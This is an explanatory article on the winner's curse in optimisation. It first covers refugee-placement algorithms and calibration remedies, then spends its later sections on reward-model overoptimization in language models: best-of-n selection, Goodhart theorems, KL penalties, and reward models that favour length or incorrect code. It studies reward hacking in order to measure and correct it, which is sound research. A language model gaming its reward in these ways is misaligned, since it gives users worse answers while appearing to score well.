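Resettlement agencies in the United States work in dozens of cities, each with a limited number of places. Some refugees have to join relatives or need a service that only certain cities offer, but an agency can send the others, known as free cases, wherever there is room. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed a method for placing them:

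1. Train a model on past refugees to predict each new arrival's chance of work in each city, using details such as age, education and country of origin.
2. Find the assignment of people to cities with the highest predicted employment, within each city's capacity.
3. Compare the predicted employment under that assignment with the employment rate that the agency's own placements achieved.

Ahani, Andersson and colleagues developed a similar tool for another American agency in 2021. The published gains in employment range from 22% to 75%. But the same predictions are used to place people in step 2 and to measure success in step 3.

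### A simulation in which no placement can help

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested the method on simulated refugees for whom no assignment could beat chance. They took the refugees' characteristics, the 43 locations and each location's share of arrivals from the 2018 study's published statistics, and they made the past placements random. Each person's chance of work was

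½ × (effect of the person) + ½ × (effect of the location)

If two people swap places, one gains exactly as much as the other loses, so all assignments that fill every place have the same expected employment.

They trained each model on 33,000 past refugees, used it to place 1,000 new free cases, and repeated the evaluation with 250 groups of new arrivals. With gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model in the 2018 study, the standard method gave an estimated rise in employment of about 60%. It also produced smaller false gains with a LASSO regression, which sets weak effects to zero, and with "honest" random forests, which average many decision trees and use separate data to shape the trees and to estimate outcomes.

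All three models passed the usual tests. For new refugees placed at random, they were fairly accurate, and their predicted chances of work matched the actual employment rates.

Ahani and colleagues had also checked their result by bootstrapping. They drew new training sets at random from the original one, retrained the model on each, and scored the same assignment. When Bastani and colleagues did this 250 times, the LASSO models still showed a false gain at least as large as before. The false gain from boosted trees shrank but was still large. The one from random forests mostly disappeared, but in other versions of the simulation their estimates had sizable errors in both directions.

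The 60% figure comes from the least stable of the three models, which is probably why it was so high. The stable LASSO model had a smaller bias, but bootstrapping didn't reveal it.

Part of the false gain is the ordinary optimizer's curse. The model makes 43 predictions for each of 1,000 people, based on an average of fewer than 800 past refugees per location, and the algorithm tends to select the high ones. But the predictions were calibrated, so they should already be adjusted for their own noise.

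### Calibrated on past placements, wrong on the chosen ones

For example, suppose half of all refugees have work experience and a 60% chance of finding a job in any city, while the other half have no experience and a 20% chance. In the past, the agency randomly sent 10% of refugees to City A and 90% to City B. With so few cases in City A, the model has not learned that experience matters there, so it predicts the average of 40% for everyone in that city.

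| Person and city | Predicted chance of work | True chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, City A | 40% | 60% |
| Inexperienced, City A | 40% | 20% |
| Experienced, City B | 60% | 60% |
| Inexperienced, City B | 20% | 20% |

These predictions are perfectly calibrated on past placements. The people with a prediction of 40% were an even mix of experienced and inexperienced refugees in City A, and 40% of them found work.

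Now 100 people arrive, half of them experienced, and each city has 50 places. The algorithm sends the experienced people to City B and the others to City A. It predicts that 30 + 20 = 50 people will find work, but only 30 + 10 = 40 do, the same number as under any other assignment, so the predicted gain of 25% does not exist. The prediction of 40% for City A was right for the mix of people who used to go there, but the algorithm now sends only people without experience, for whom it is too high.

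Calibration on past placements shows only that, among people with the same prediction, errors average zero in the cities where the agency used to send them. The disappointment depends on the errors in the cities where the algorithm sends them. As with the three oil ventures, considering all the estimates together would solve this. Someone with predictions of 40% in City A and 20% in City B really has a 20% chance in both.

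Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. In their example, a person's outcome is b × x plus noise in either city, where x is some characteristic that averages zero. Almost all past refugees went to City B, so the data can't establish whether outcomes rise with x in both cities or only in City B. The regression attributes half of the effect to each possibility. It then predicts bx in City B, which is right, but bx/2 in City A, so City A looks better for anyone with x below zero. If x follows a standard bell curve, the predicted gain is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20b per person, and the real gain is zero.

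Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second model trained on different refugees divides the effect in the same way. Splitting removes only the errors that differ by chance between the two halves. Unlike the users set aside in a website test, most refugees in the second half were never sent to the recommended city. More data would eventually fix the ridge regression if City A's share of refugees stayed the same. But in the proof, that share shrinks as the data grow, so the model becomes almost perfectly accurate on past placements while the false gain remains.

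### A larger false promise from a more accurate model

In the paper's other example, the model has the wrong shape. An agency chooses the amount t of some treatment, between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of y_max at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The agency has unlimited past data, with every amount equally common, and fits a straight line through the origin.

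1. The slope of the best-fitting line is the average of t × outcome divided by the average of t².
2. The first average is (1 + t₀)y_max/6 and the second is 1/3, so the slope is (1 + t₀)y_max/2.
3. The line always rises, so the agency chooses t = 1 and expects an outcome of (1 + t₀)y_max/2.
4. The real outcome at t = 1 is 0.

The table shows the results for a peak of 100. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error on past data.

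| Location of the peak (t₀) | Typical error on past data | Promised outcome | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.95 | 0 |

As the peak moves to the right, the line fits the past data better and the predicted gain becomes more exaggerated. The large errors all fall in a narrow range near t = 1, so they hardly affect the average error, but the agency's choice is in that range. Retraining on another sample gives the same line.

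Bastani and colleagues count this model as well calibrated because it is so accurate. It isn't strictly calibrated, because predictions above 98.5 in the third row are followed by outcomes averaging 50. But an ordinary check could easily miss this. If an analyst sorted the predictions into ten equal groups, the top group would have an average prediction of 94.5 and an average outcome of 90.9.

### How common the method is

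To see how often researchers evaluate decisions this way, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, then read those themselves. They found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. All but two calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model for both the decision and the evaluation.

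Twenty-five of the 53 papers defended their figures by citing the model's accuracy, 19 its stability and seven its calibration. Four trained a separate evaluation model on data they had set aside. Nine gave confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for an optimizer having chosen the decision. The survey shows that readers of these papers have little basis for telling whether the reported gains are real, but it doesn't show how many were false.

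### Weighting real outcomes

An evaluation doesn't need predictions if the agency knows how likely each past placement was. Inverse probability weighting uses only the people who went where the algorithm would have sent them, and divides each outcome by the probability of that placement.

In the two-city example, take 100 past refugees. On average, 45 experienced people went to City B and five inexperienced people went to City A, as the algorithm recommends. Of these, 27 and one found work. The estimate for all 100 is

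27/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 30 + 10 = 40 jobs

This is the right answer, although the model predicted 50. The method requires that past placements were random, or at least depended only on recorded details, and that every recommended placement had some chance of occurring. The evaluation must also use people who were not in the training data.

The disadvantage is that the weighted estimates are noisy. Each job found by one of the five people in City A counts as ten, and about a third of the time none of them finds work. With more locations, fewer refugees will have gone where the algorithm recommends. If 43 locations had equal shares, only about 23 of 1,000 would have, and an employment rate based on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In the simulations, the weighted estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful.

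Augmented weighting reduces the noise by starting from the model's prediction and using the matching cases only to correct it. In the example, the model predicted two jobs for the five people in City A, but only one found work, so the correction is (1 − 2)/0.1, or −10, and the estimate falls from 50 to 40. If the placement probabilities are correct, the estimate is right on average however bad the model is, and a good model makes it more precise.

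### What real placements show

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee teams before publishing it, and the 2018 team responded with new estimates. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied weighting to the records of a large American agency, whose past placements of free cases were close to random. About 34% of the refugees had found work. The table gives the estimated gain in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

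| Placements evaluated | Model's predictions | Weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Same, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| All of 2016, newer model | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Same, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

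Pooling treats all locations with less than 1% of placements as a single location, and distributes the people assigned to it at random among them. This reduces the noise but gives up any benefit from matching people to particular small locations.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. The weighted estimates make it unlikely that the whole gain was false, and they are not consistently lower than the model's. They were higher when the team simulated placing people one by one as they arrived. But the intervals are so wide that the 2018 prediction could still be twice the real gain. The rows also share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

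The team suggests that its models avoided the curse because they shrink predictions towards the average, and so probably understate how much a good match helps. A model will understate the benefit if it shrinks the differences between cities for the same person. But shrinking the differences between people within one city, as in City A, can create differences between cities that aren't real. The 2018 study allows this error because it trained a separate model for each location. The newer analysis used one joint model for all the small locations, which should make the error less likely.

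A randomised trial avoids these problems by placing people where the algorithm recommends and waiting for the results. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority assigned each of about 2,000 cases either to the canton the algorithm recommended or to a random one. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, and neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew who was in which group. Over three years, the randomly placed refugees worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10%, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points.

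The gains from matching are probably real, but smaller than the original forecast. The 2018 study predicted that matching would raise third-year employment among refugees in Switzerland from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points. The closest figure from the trial is a gain of 4.6 points after 36 months, from a base of 44.8%. The winner's curse could explain the shortfall, but so could the conditions the real system worked under. It had to keep nationalities balanced across cantons, place people without information about later arrivals, and use fewer details about each person.

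Predictions for the system Switzerland used were closer to the trial's results. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial found 3.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7. The models also predicted a gain for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial detected none. Those predictions relied on job-market data from before the pandemic, and the models' rankings of the top cantons had little relation to who found work. The trial's results appeared more than six years after the first placement.

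### Multicalibration

Weighting measures a model's error on the placements an algorithm chooses. Another approach is to correct the model until that error is close to zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a standard of fairness. It requires predictions to be right on average within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2025) defines the groups by the choices that matching rules make.

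They start with any model and a fixed list of matching rules. One rule might halve all the predictions for a certain city before finding the best assignment. They then adjust the predictions to meet two conditions, each to within ε/2 on average:

- For every rule on the list, the new predictions give the right total for the pairs that the rule selects using the old predictions.
- The new predictions also give the right total for the pairs in the assignment that looks best according to the new predictions themselves.

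The second condition limits the average disappointment to ε/2. Together, the conditions guarantee that choosing the best-looking assignment under the new predictions is at least as good on average, to within ε, as using the best rule on the list with the old ones. The proof has three steps:

1. By the first condition, the real value of any listed rule's assignment is at most ε/2 above its value under the new predictions.
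2. The chosen assignment has the highest value under the new predictions, so its predicted value is at least as high.
3. By the second condition, the chosen assignment's real value is at most ε/2 below its predicted value.

In the two-city example, predictions of 50% for experienced people and 30% for inexperienced people, in either city, would satisfy both conditions. Every assignment would then have a correct predicted total of 40 jobs, so the false gain disappears. The predictions are still 10 points too low for one group and 10 points too high for the other, because the guarantee covers only the total. It also doesn't cover unlisted rules that do better than every listed one.

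Multicalibration needs a lot of data. In a test on simulated graphs with 45 possible pairs, the corrected predictions overtook the best listed rule after about 260,000 examples at a tolerance of 1/4. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues point out that trying every rule and keeping the best would take fewer examples but wouldn't improve the predictions.

Each example also has to include the value of every possible pair, but refugee records cover only one city per person. An agency could estimate the missing totals by weighting, as augmented weighting does, but this would bring back the noise.

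### Decision calibration

Ordinary calibration gives a strong guarantee for a single probability. As *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains, someone who sees only a calibrated probability of rain can do no better on average than to act as if it were the true probability, whatever they stand to lose from getting wet or carrying an umbrella. This guarantee doesn't cover the placement algorithm because the algorithm compares many probabilities for each person.

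When a forecast gives many probabilities, such as one for each of several skin diseases, full calibration requires every combination of probabilities to match how often the diseases occur when that combination is forecast. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of diseases, and so can the data needed to check them. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker condition for people who choose among a limited number of actions, K.

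Suppose that a hospital assigns a loss to each combination of disease and action, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. This divides all possible forecasts into at most K regions with straight boundaries, one for each action. Forecasts are decision calibrated if, for every such division, the average forecast in each region equals the average outcome there. The hospital then has two guarantees:

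- The average loss it calculates from the forecasts is the average loss it will actually suffer.
- On average, its rule does at least as well as any rule that would be optimal for some other set of losses with K actions.

The second guarantee follows from the same argument as the matching theorem. The forecasts give the right average loss for both rules, and the hospital's rule has the lower loss according to the forecasts, so its real loss cannot be higher than the other rule's.

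Both guarantees hold only for decision rules that use the forecast alone. If a doctor also uses the patient's age, the forecasts may be wrong on average for the patients the doctor selects, and ruling this out requires multicalibration. The guarantees also hold only on average over all patients, not for each individual patient.

The correction algorithm finds the division with the largest errors, shifts the forecasts in each region by their average error, and repeats. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diseases. Zhao and colleagues tested it on images of skin lesions in seven categories, using the example of a hospital that had to decide whether to treat. Before correction, real losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied, and afterwards they almost matched. In a wider test with 500 random sets of losses, the decisions themselves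 improved only slightly.

The guarantee against other rules doesn't cover many rules, such as treating only when the forecast probability of cancer is between 20% and 30%. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, prove a different result that covers these too. Among all rules based on the forecast, acting as if the forecast were true gives the best expected result in the worst case consistent with decision calibration. Another rule might do better in practice, but the hospital can't tell which one from the guarantee alone. If the forecasts satisfy only a weaker condition, the safest rule may be to act on a more pessimistic version of them.

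*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures of calibration error for checking such guarantees. A low error on these measures limits the harm to any decision maker, and an analyst can estimate the error from samples at close to the fastest possible rate.

These methods are easier to apply to diagnosis than to placement. A lesion is malignant or benign whether or not the hospital treats it, so a later biopsy can check the forecast either way. A refugee's employment depends on the city, and the agency sees the result only in the city it chose.

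## Language-model answers picked by a reward model: extreme scores and heavy-tailed errors

Unlike a resettlement agency, a language model's developer can have people judge any answer the model writes, including the rejected ones, but the answers whose quality matters most are rare.

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Its score is therefore an estimate (x) of how good people would find an answer (v). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats best-of-n selection as a case of the winner's curse.

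In the bell-curve examples so far, comparing more options increased the disappointment but also led to a better choice. When a reward model picks the answer, comparing more answers can lead to a worse choice.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true value. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. The smaller models then chose among up to 60,000 answers.

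As n grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off or fell. It closely followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the language model usually writes. Formally, d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. This makes d about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

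The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked after more selection. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers. As n grew to 1,024, accuracy typically rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

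### Best-of-n as a reading of the calibration curve

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain the pattern in terms of calibration. Each answer the language model might write to a prompt has a rank u by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u), the average true value of answers at rank u, is a calibration curve with ranks in place of scores.

An answer at rank u wins if the other n − 1 answers all rank lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the chosen answer's average true value is

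V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1

At n = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% by reward-model score. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark that averages over all answers and still choose badly.

The formula also shows that only the order of the scores matters, so squeezing extreme scores into a narrow range doesn't change which answer wins. Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q, so V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere.

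Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that V has at most one turning point whatever the true values are. This can't be right in general. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, and the top 1% are worth 0, except for the top 0.001%, which are worth 1. The average value is then 0.49 for a single answer, 0.90 for the highest-scoring of four, 0.01 for the highest-scoring of 1,000, and nearly 1 for the highest-scoring of a million. A developer who stops at the first peak may miss a higher one, although few could generate enough answers to reach it.

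### How the shape of the errors bends the curve

Suppose that x = v + error, where the error is independent of the true value v, and v follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance t². Tweedie's formula, used earlier to correct the website experiments, required the errors to follow a bell curve. Here the true values follow one and the errors can have any shape, so the formula applies with true value and error swapped.

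1. Applied to the error, it gives E[error | x] = x + t² × (slope of log f at x), where f is the density of the scores.
2. The true value is the score minus the error, so E[v | x] = −t² × (slope of log f at x).

The expected true value at a given score therefore depends on how steeply the log density is falling there. With bell-curve errors, the formula again reduces to ordinary shrinkage, and the expected value keeps rising in proportion to the score. If the density eventually falls exponentially, the slope of the log density becomes constant, and so does the expected value. If the density falls like 1/xᵏ, the slope approaches zero, and the expected value falls back towards the average.

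The table compares three kinds of error, each with a variance of 3, when true values have a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density is roughly proportional to 1/x⁴ far from zero.

| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve errors | Expected true value, exponential tails | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
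| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Moderate scores are more informative when errors are heavy-tailed than when they follow a bell curve, because most errors are smaller and a few huge ones account for much of the variance. The highest of 10 scores is typically about 2.6, where the expected true value is 0.94, but the highest of 1,000 is typically about 12, where the expected true value is only about 0.3.

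This is because an extreme score needs an unlikely explanation, and the least unlikely one is usually right. Under a bell curve, a value of 5 is improbable and a value of 10 is far more so. A score of 10 is then more likely to come from a good answer and a lucky error, each contributing about 5, than from an average answer with an error of 10. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 10 is only moderately rarer than an error of 5, so the score more likely comes from an average answer with a large error.

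### What the theorems assume

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, set out this argument for general distributions. The formal version in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, has these conditions:

- The true value and the error are independent, and the true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
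- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p > 1, the probability that v exceeds a level T, multiplied by Tᵖ, becomes negligible compared with the probability that the error exceeds T.

The average true value of options scoring above a threshold then returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. A companion theorem covers errors with very light tails, for which the chance of exceeding T + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding T as T grows. With such errors, if true values have no upper limit, the average true value of options scoring above the threshold grows without limit. Exponential tails meet neither theorem's condition on the error, which is consistent with the plateau in the table.

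"Catastrophic" means only that selection ends up achieving nothing. One commenter objected that this is hardly a catastrophe, since it leaves the chooser where they started. According to the post's reply, the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and a model no better aligned than before its alignment training would still be a bad outcome.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further selection is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the average true value of the selected options levels off as selection tightens. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back towards one half. A high overall correlation between score and value gives little protection. By their rough rule for power-law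 errors, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% but no smaller fraction, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

In all these results, the reward model's errors are independent of the answers' true quality, so best-of-n can't do worse on average than picking an answer at random, however heavy the errors' tails are. For any given error, a better answer gets a higher score and is therefore more likely to be picked.

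When errors depend on true values, even bell-curve errors can ruin the choice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard bell curve. Answers worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. A score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre answer with a huge error, because an answer truly worth 10 is far rarer. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches 1 (the paper gives 0). If every answer had errors of this size, the expected true value would grow without limit, so making the best answers' scores more accurate makes the highest scores less useful.

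If bad answers are more prone to extreme scoring errors, the selected answers can be worse than average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. The average true value of the selected options then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

### Penalties for straying from the base model

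Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to write high-scoring answers. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the answers within the range where the reward model is reliable.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's answers exceed a score of T with probability 1/T³. Training could make answers above 1,000 appear 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, which would raise the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If training instead made answers above one million appear once in 100,000 times, the average would also rise by about 15, but the divergence would be 0.0003. The model would still write almost exactly what it wrote before, so the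 average true value of its answers would barely change if true values are light-tailed. If scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150.

The penalty works better if errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed. The best trained model then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(x/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. This factor equals e^(v/b) × e^(error/b), so better answers become more common regardless of the errors. If true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the model's answers grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

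The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training will reach them. Capping the scores would rule out these solutions, though it could change a best-of-n choice only by creating ties. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that a penalty based on a different measure, Rényi divergence, limits score inflation even when the tails are heavy.

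### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly like a bell curve. So did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.

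This is indirect evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models, because the team measured the scores rather than the errors. A search also can't cover every possible string. More recently, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reported experiments suggesting that an attacker can produce heavy tails by exploiting weaknesses in a reward model.

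Light tails also don't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the fall probably happens because the errors depend on the true value.

Gui and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers that reward models score highest. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt, each already marked right or wrong. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code, and in four of them the top-scored answers were clearly less accurate than average.

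| Reward model, on code | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

For the last three models, picking a program at random worked better than picking the highest-scoring one. Independent errors can't cause this, however heavy their tails, so these reward models must have tended to overrate incorrect programs. But most combinations showed no problem at the highest scores, at least with up to 32 answers.

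### Choosing by calibrated scores

In the table of expected values, the column for heavy-tailed errors gives the calibrated score. It peaks at about 1.0 for a raw score slightly above 3, then falls, so someone who chooses by calibrated score will prefer an answer with a raw score of 3 to one with a raw score of 10. If the answers are independent, the chosen answer's value will match its calibrated score on average. With 1,000 answers to choose from, that value will average about 1.0, compared with about a third for the answer with the highest raw score.

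Unlike the usual correction for equally noisy estimates, this correction changes the ranking, so it improves the choice as well as the forecast. The best of the 1,000 answers is worth 3.2 on average, but in this example an answer's expected value is never much above 1.0, whatever its score, so generating more answers hardly helps. Finding better answers requires other evidence, such as the results of running the code or scores from a second reward model that makes different mistakes.

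More human comparisons also improve the score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the average gain from selection when true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s × √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, and the best of those 2M can't be very far above average. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true values, and selection used up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M.

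### Learning the top of the curve

Calibrating the scores requires the true values of answers that score as high as the eventual winner, and ordinary samples contain few of these. Gui and colleagues show that if a reward model goes wrong only on the top 1 in 10,000 answers, the average true value of the chosen answer changes by at most 1% of the full range of values when there are 100 answers to choose from. With 10,000 answers, the change can reach 63%. A test with 100 answers per prompt therefore can't establish that choosing among 10,000 is safe.

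Developers have an advantage over a company facing one very large decision because they can generate more cases. To get human judgements of 100 answers scoring in the top 1 in 1,000, they need to generate about 100,000 answers, but people need to judge only those 100. This works as long as the judges can recognise a good answer. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If judges were fooled in this way, developers would calibrate the score to an answer's apparent quality rather than its actual quality.

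A simpler use of such data is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to find reward models whose highest-scoring answers were worse than average and to choose a maximum n for them. They then tested this limit on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, accuracy rose by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. Measuring ordinary ranking accuracy identified the cases that needed a limit almost as well as testing the top scores.

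Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of true values to find the n with the highest average quality. It can also tune a softer rule that picks answers at random but favors higher-scoring ones. In one test, the researchers reversed the reward model's ranking of the top 5% of answers and left the rest correct. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the tuned soft rule picked answers about 10% better than best-of-n did.

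Hsu and colleagues try to choose good answers without knowing their true values. For each prompt, they measure how the scores are distributed near the top of a bounded scale and choose more cautiously when many answers crowd there. They call this a heavy tail, although it is not the kind in the theorems. The method did better than best-of-n in their tests, but scores alone can't generally be used to tell whether an extreme score comes from a huge error. If true values and errors swapped distributions, the scores would look the same, even though extreme scores that had come from huge errors would now come from excellent answers.

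### Regressional and extremal failures

Thomas and Kwa assumed independent errors because they wanted to model regressional Goodhart, but they say extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall. With independent errors, the reward model makes the same kinds of mistake at every level of quality, and selecting for extreme scores picks out the largest mistakes. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and quality changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

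They think extremal failures mainly caused the fall in their gold scores. Bell-curve errors alone would have made the gold score rise steadily with the small model's score. Heavy-tailed errors could also have made the gold score fall, but not below the level of a random answer, and the curve they fitted falls below that level if extended far enough.

Calibration can deal with either kind of failure in best-of-n if it uses enough high-scoring answers from the same language model. Increasing n reaches rarer answers but doesn't change how good an answer with a given score is on average. But the calibration data must match the choice being made, as in refugee placement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a correction that removes the overall link between score and length across a pool of answers. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, and among those answers the correction can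 leave some of the link or even reverse it.

Training the language model is more difficult because it changes which answers get written. An answer written by the original model may score 3 because it is good, while one written by the trained model may score 3 only because it is long. A calibration curve based on the original model's answers would then be wrong for the trained model's answers, even at scores that used to be common. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds with a new reward model each time raises the final gold score by βd × log k, where β is now the coefficient for training. The extra rounds reduce the loss that they attribute to extremal failures but do not change the regressional part.
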